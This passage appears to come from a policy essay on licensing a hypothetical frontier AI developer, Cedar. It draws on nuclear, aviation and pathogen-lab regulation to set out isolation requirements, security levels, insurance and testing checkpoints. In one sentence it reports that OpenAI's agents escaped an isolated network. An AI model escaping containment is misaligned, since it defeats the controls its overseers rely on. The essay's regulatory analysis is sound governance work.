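The nuclear rules partly accommodate an applicant that needs to run its product to learn about it. While a hearing on the full license continues, the applicant can ask to test the reactor at up to 1 percent of full power. If another party objects, the presiding officer must first rule on the disputed safety questions that bear on the test. Cedar could similarly get permission to train and test its model in isolation. The comparison is imperfect because engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behavior before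 they start it, and Cedar can't do that for its model.

Nuclear applicants can also use more kinds of evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Design requirements*, written for newer reactors, an applicant can show that a safety feature works through analysis, test programs, prototypes, operating experience or a combination. In 2026 the NRC also made it easier to reuse evidence from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department had already authorized. The applicant must explain how the earlier work satisfies the NRC's rules and address any changes in the design, the site or the hazards. FedScoop reports that some critics feared the change would bypass independent review, and that the NRC replied that it had not handed its decisions to any other agency.

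An AI agency could accept another federal body's tests of the same model in this way. It should be more careful about using tests of a rival's model to judge Cedar's. Two models trained with the same amount of compute may have quite different abilities, unlike two reactors built to the same design, which should behave alike.

### How long it can take to judge a company

The restart of a reactor at Three Mile Island shows that facts about a company can be hard to establish. After the accident at Unit 2 in March 1979, the NRC ordered Unit 1 to stay shut while the agency examined the equipment, the emergency plans and the management. The NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1985) describes what followed.

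In August 1981 a licensing board judged the managers mostly favorably, and in December it approved the equipment, subject to repairs. But investigators were already looking into cheating by reactor operators on their license exams, and a former operator alleged that staff at Unit 2 had falsified leak tests before the accident. The company that had run the plant later pleaded guilty to one criminal count connected with the leak test allegations and did not contest six others.

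The plant's new operating company replaced its president and added three outside directors, who formed a safety committee with its own staff. The NRC made the larger board and the committee conditions of the restart. It also required its approval before most of Unit 2's former operators could hold responsible jobs at Unit 1. The NRC allowed the restart in May 1985, after more than 155 days of hearings. The only two issues still open at that point concerned management.

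The case supports treating management as a separate question, since new equipment would not have fixed dishonest record-keeping. It also weakens the idea that a license based on facts about the applicant would be quick or uncontroversial. Inspectors needed years to decide whether they could trust this company, even though they can check in an afternoon whether a safety committee exists.

### Aviation's two certificates

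The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) judges aircraft and airlines separately. A type certificate approves an aircraft's design, while an Air Carrier Certificate allows a company to run an airline. The Air Carrier Certificate depends on facts about the company, including its managers' qualifications, which have their own sections in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Applicability* (2013).

The FAA also issues each airline operations specifications, which limit what it may do. An airline can't fly in a region unless its specifications allow it, according to the eCFR. An AI license could set similar limits. Cedar's license might permit one training run of up to 3 × 10²⁶ operations on an isolated network, and forbid Cedar to give outsiders access to the model or use it to build a successor.

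Aviation is the best precedent for licensing a company separately from testing its products. When an airline applies for a certificate, the FAA doesn't repeat the design tests on its aircraft, but only because it has already approved those designs. If Congress created a license for AI companies without also requiring approval of their models, a well-run developer could obtain a license and release a model that nobody had tested.

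A well-managed airline would also have been unlikely to find the flaw in Boeing's 737 MAX software. Cedar would both build and run its model, so inspectors could examine its design process as well as its operations. That would help them find careless work, but a careful developer can still be surprised by what its model can do.

### Laboratories and a list of pathogens

The federal government keeps a list of "select agents", pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, including the Ebola virus. A laboratory needs a registration to possess anything on the list, and this registration works like a license because the Federal Select Agent Program can refuse or revoke it. A laboratory that wants to keep Ebola doesn't have to show the government how dangerous the virus is, because it is already on the list.

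The conditions mostly concern the laboratory and its people. The laboratory must name a Responsible Official, whom the program approves after a security check by the FBI. The official must know the rules well enough to ensure the laboratory follows them, according to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Responsible Official User Manual*. If the official leaves, the laboratory can keep its pathogens only by appointing another approved person. Registration lasts at most three years, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Registration and related security risk assessments*. The laboratory must also comply with the rules for every agent on its registration, even one it doesn't possess (eCFR).

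That last rule would suit Cedar, which could have its security and named officers in place before the model existed. But the program can skip assessing danger in each application only because officials assess it when they write the list. Congress told them to consider a pathogen's effect on health, how easily it spreads, and whether treatments and vaccines work. The most dangerous agents on the list also require tighter security.

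Frontier models are much harder to list than pathogens. Ebola was a known disease long before the program began, but Cedar's model will be new. The agency could list every model above a compute threshold, but it would be doing so without knowing which were dangerous. Even laboratories registered for a listed pathogen need separate approval for certain experiments, such as some that would make it resistant to drugs. A company license would likewise need a way to stop the company from turning a permitted model into a much more dangerous one.

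### Replacing a risk estimate with a default

One argument for granting a license without evaluation results is that inspectors can check who is able to copy the weights, whether the monitors are running, whether an executive has lied, and whether the insurance is real. None of these checks requires an agreed test of whether a model could help start an epidemic. Given the limits of current tests, their results may also be better evidence than a test score.

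A precautionary default, a rule about what the agency must assume when it lacks evidence, could fill the remaining gap. The agency would assume that Cedar's model will be dangerous, so it would require strong security, a network with no outside connection and the full $2 billion of insurance, and would allow no outside users. Cedar could apply for lighter duties once it had evaluation results.

The NRC already does something like this with the money that plant owners set aside for dismantling a reactor. A regulation lists minimum amounts in a table, so the NRC can require a sum without a separate estimate for each plant. Under a July 2026 proposal, some applicants with new reactors could set aside less if they submitted a cost estimate for their own design, according to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026). That exception would give them a reason to produce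 an estimate.

For Cedar, defaults work for most of the company-level rows. A license can require a flat amount of insurance and a common level of security for Cedar's weights. It can also require complete isolation instead of an estimate of how good the model is at escaping, although OpenAI's agents escaped from a network whose isolation the company had already tested. For the safety of a particular model, the only cautious default is to forbid its release, which removes the need for an estimate but leaves Cedar with no way to sell its models.

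Caution can also be expensive. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the July proposal would remove "unnecessary conservatism", and the agency thinks the whole overhaul could save it and the industry up to $1.86 billion. In June the NRC (2026) proposed replacing its prescriptive security rules with ones aimed at "credible risks". The old rules had lasted for decades, which suggests that an AI agency could rely on defaults for a long time. But developers would probably press for relief, and the agency would need some measure of danger to decide when to grant it.

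### How much is enough

The opposing argument is that a default still depends on an estimate of the model's danger but leaves that estimate unstated. If the agency requires SL3 security, it is assuming that the leading intelligence services won't make a serious attempt to steal the model, or that the country can tolerate the theft. If it requires $2 billion of insurance, it has chosen to leave larger losses uncovered. Cedar could obey every condition and still lose a model far more dangerous than the agency expected.

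The agency also cannot solve this problem by always requiring the highest security level, SL5. RAND concluded that no company could reach SL5 in 2024, so no company could have qualified for a license that required it then.

The agency has to know how much harm to expect from a theft, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose SL4 would cost Cedar $500 million a year more than SL3 and would cut the annual chance of theft from 5 percent to 1 percent. The extra spending is worthwhile if the expected harm from a theft exceeds $12.5 billion, because 4 percent of that is $500 million.

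Suppose officials think there is a 20 percent chance that the model is dangerous enough for a theft to cause $100 billion of harm, and otherwise expect little harm. The expected harm from a theft is $20 billion, so they should require SL4. If good evaluation results later lowered that chance to 5 percent, the expected harm would fall to $5 billion and SL3 would be enough.

The agency therefore only has to know whether the expected harm is above or below $12.5 billion, not its exact size, and it can require SL4 before Cedar has any results. But it would be guessing at the 20 percent figure if it had no evaluations from anyone, and the best source for that figure is probably tests of earlier models.

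Nuclear regulation has moved further toward explicit estimates of this kind. According to a 2026 article on Mondaq by the law firm K&L Gates, the NRC's new optional rules for reactors make probabilistic risk assessment central to security planning. This method estimates how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. The NRC has decades of reactor data for these estimates, but the corresponding numbers for frontier AI would be much less reliable.

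The objection is strongest on the table's questions about how strict a condition should be. It is weak against the honesty requirement, because a company that lies about break-ins should not have a license, whether or not its model is worth stealing. It is also weak on who needs a license, which regulators can decide by budget, and on whether a company has an insurance policy.

It also doesn't prove that Cedar must submit results of its own. The agency can base its defaults on other developers' tests and revise them every year. This is less safe if Cedar uses a new training method or plans a model well beyond any that exist, because the earlier tests would be weaker evidence about Cedar's model. The agency could then allow Cedar only a smaller training run and require tests before permitting a larger one.

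### A licensed company and a safe model

Granting Cedar a license means deciding that the company is fit to do frontier work under certain conditions, not that the model it later trains will be safe. The agency can judge the company's fitness without evaluation results from Cedar, but to judge the model's safety it would need to know what the finished model can do and how well its safeguards work.

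Some proposals already separate licensing a company from approving its systems. Jayapal's framework would require both a company charter and federal approval of high-risk systems. Officials and certified nonprofits could then keep testing systems already in use, Broadband Breakfast reports. The framework from Senator Blumenthal's office separates the two less clearly. Cedar might satisfy it with a good testing program, and customers might assume the government had judged the model itself.

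Congress could reduce that confusion by restricting how developers advertise. Airlines can't advertise flights the FAA hasn't authorized them to make. An AI law could similarly forbid Cedar to offer a model the agency hadn't approved, or to present its company license as proof that a model was safe.

Cedar's first license would cover only training and testing in isolation. It would require Cedar to test the model and report the results at set points in the training run, for example after every tenth of the planned compute. If the tests revealed a new ability to break into networks, the agency could require stronger isolation before training continued. If Cedar skipped a test, an inspector could prove it from the records, and the agency could stop the run without having to show that the model was dangerous.
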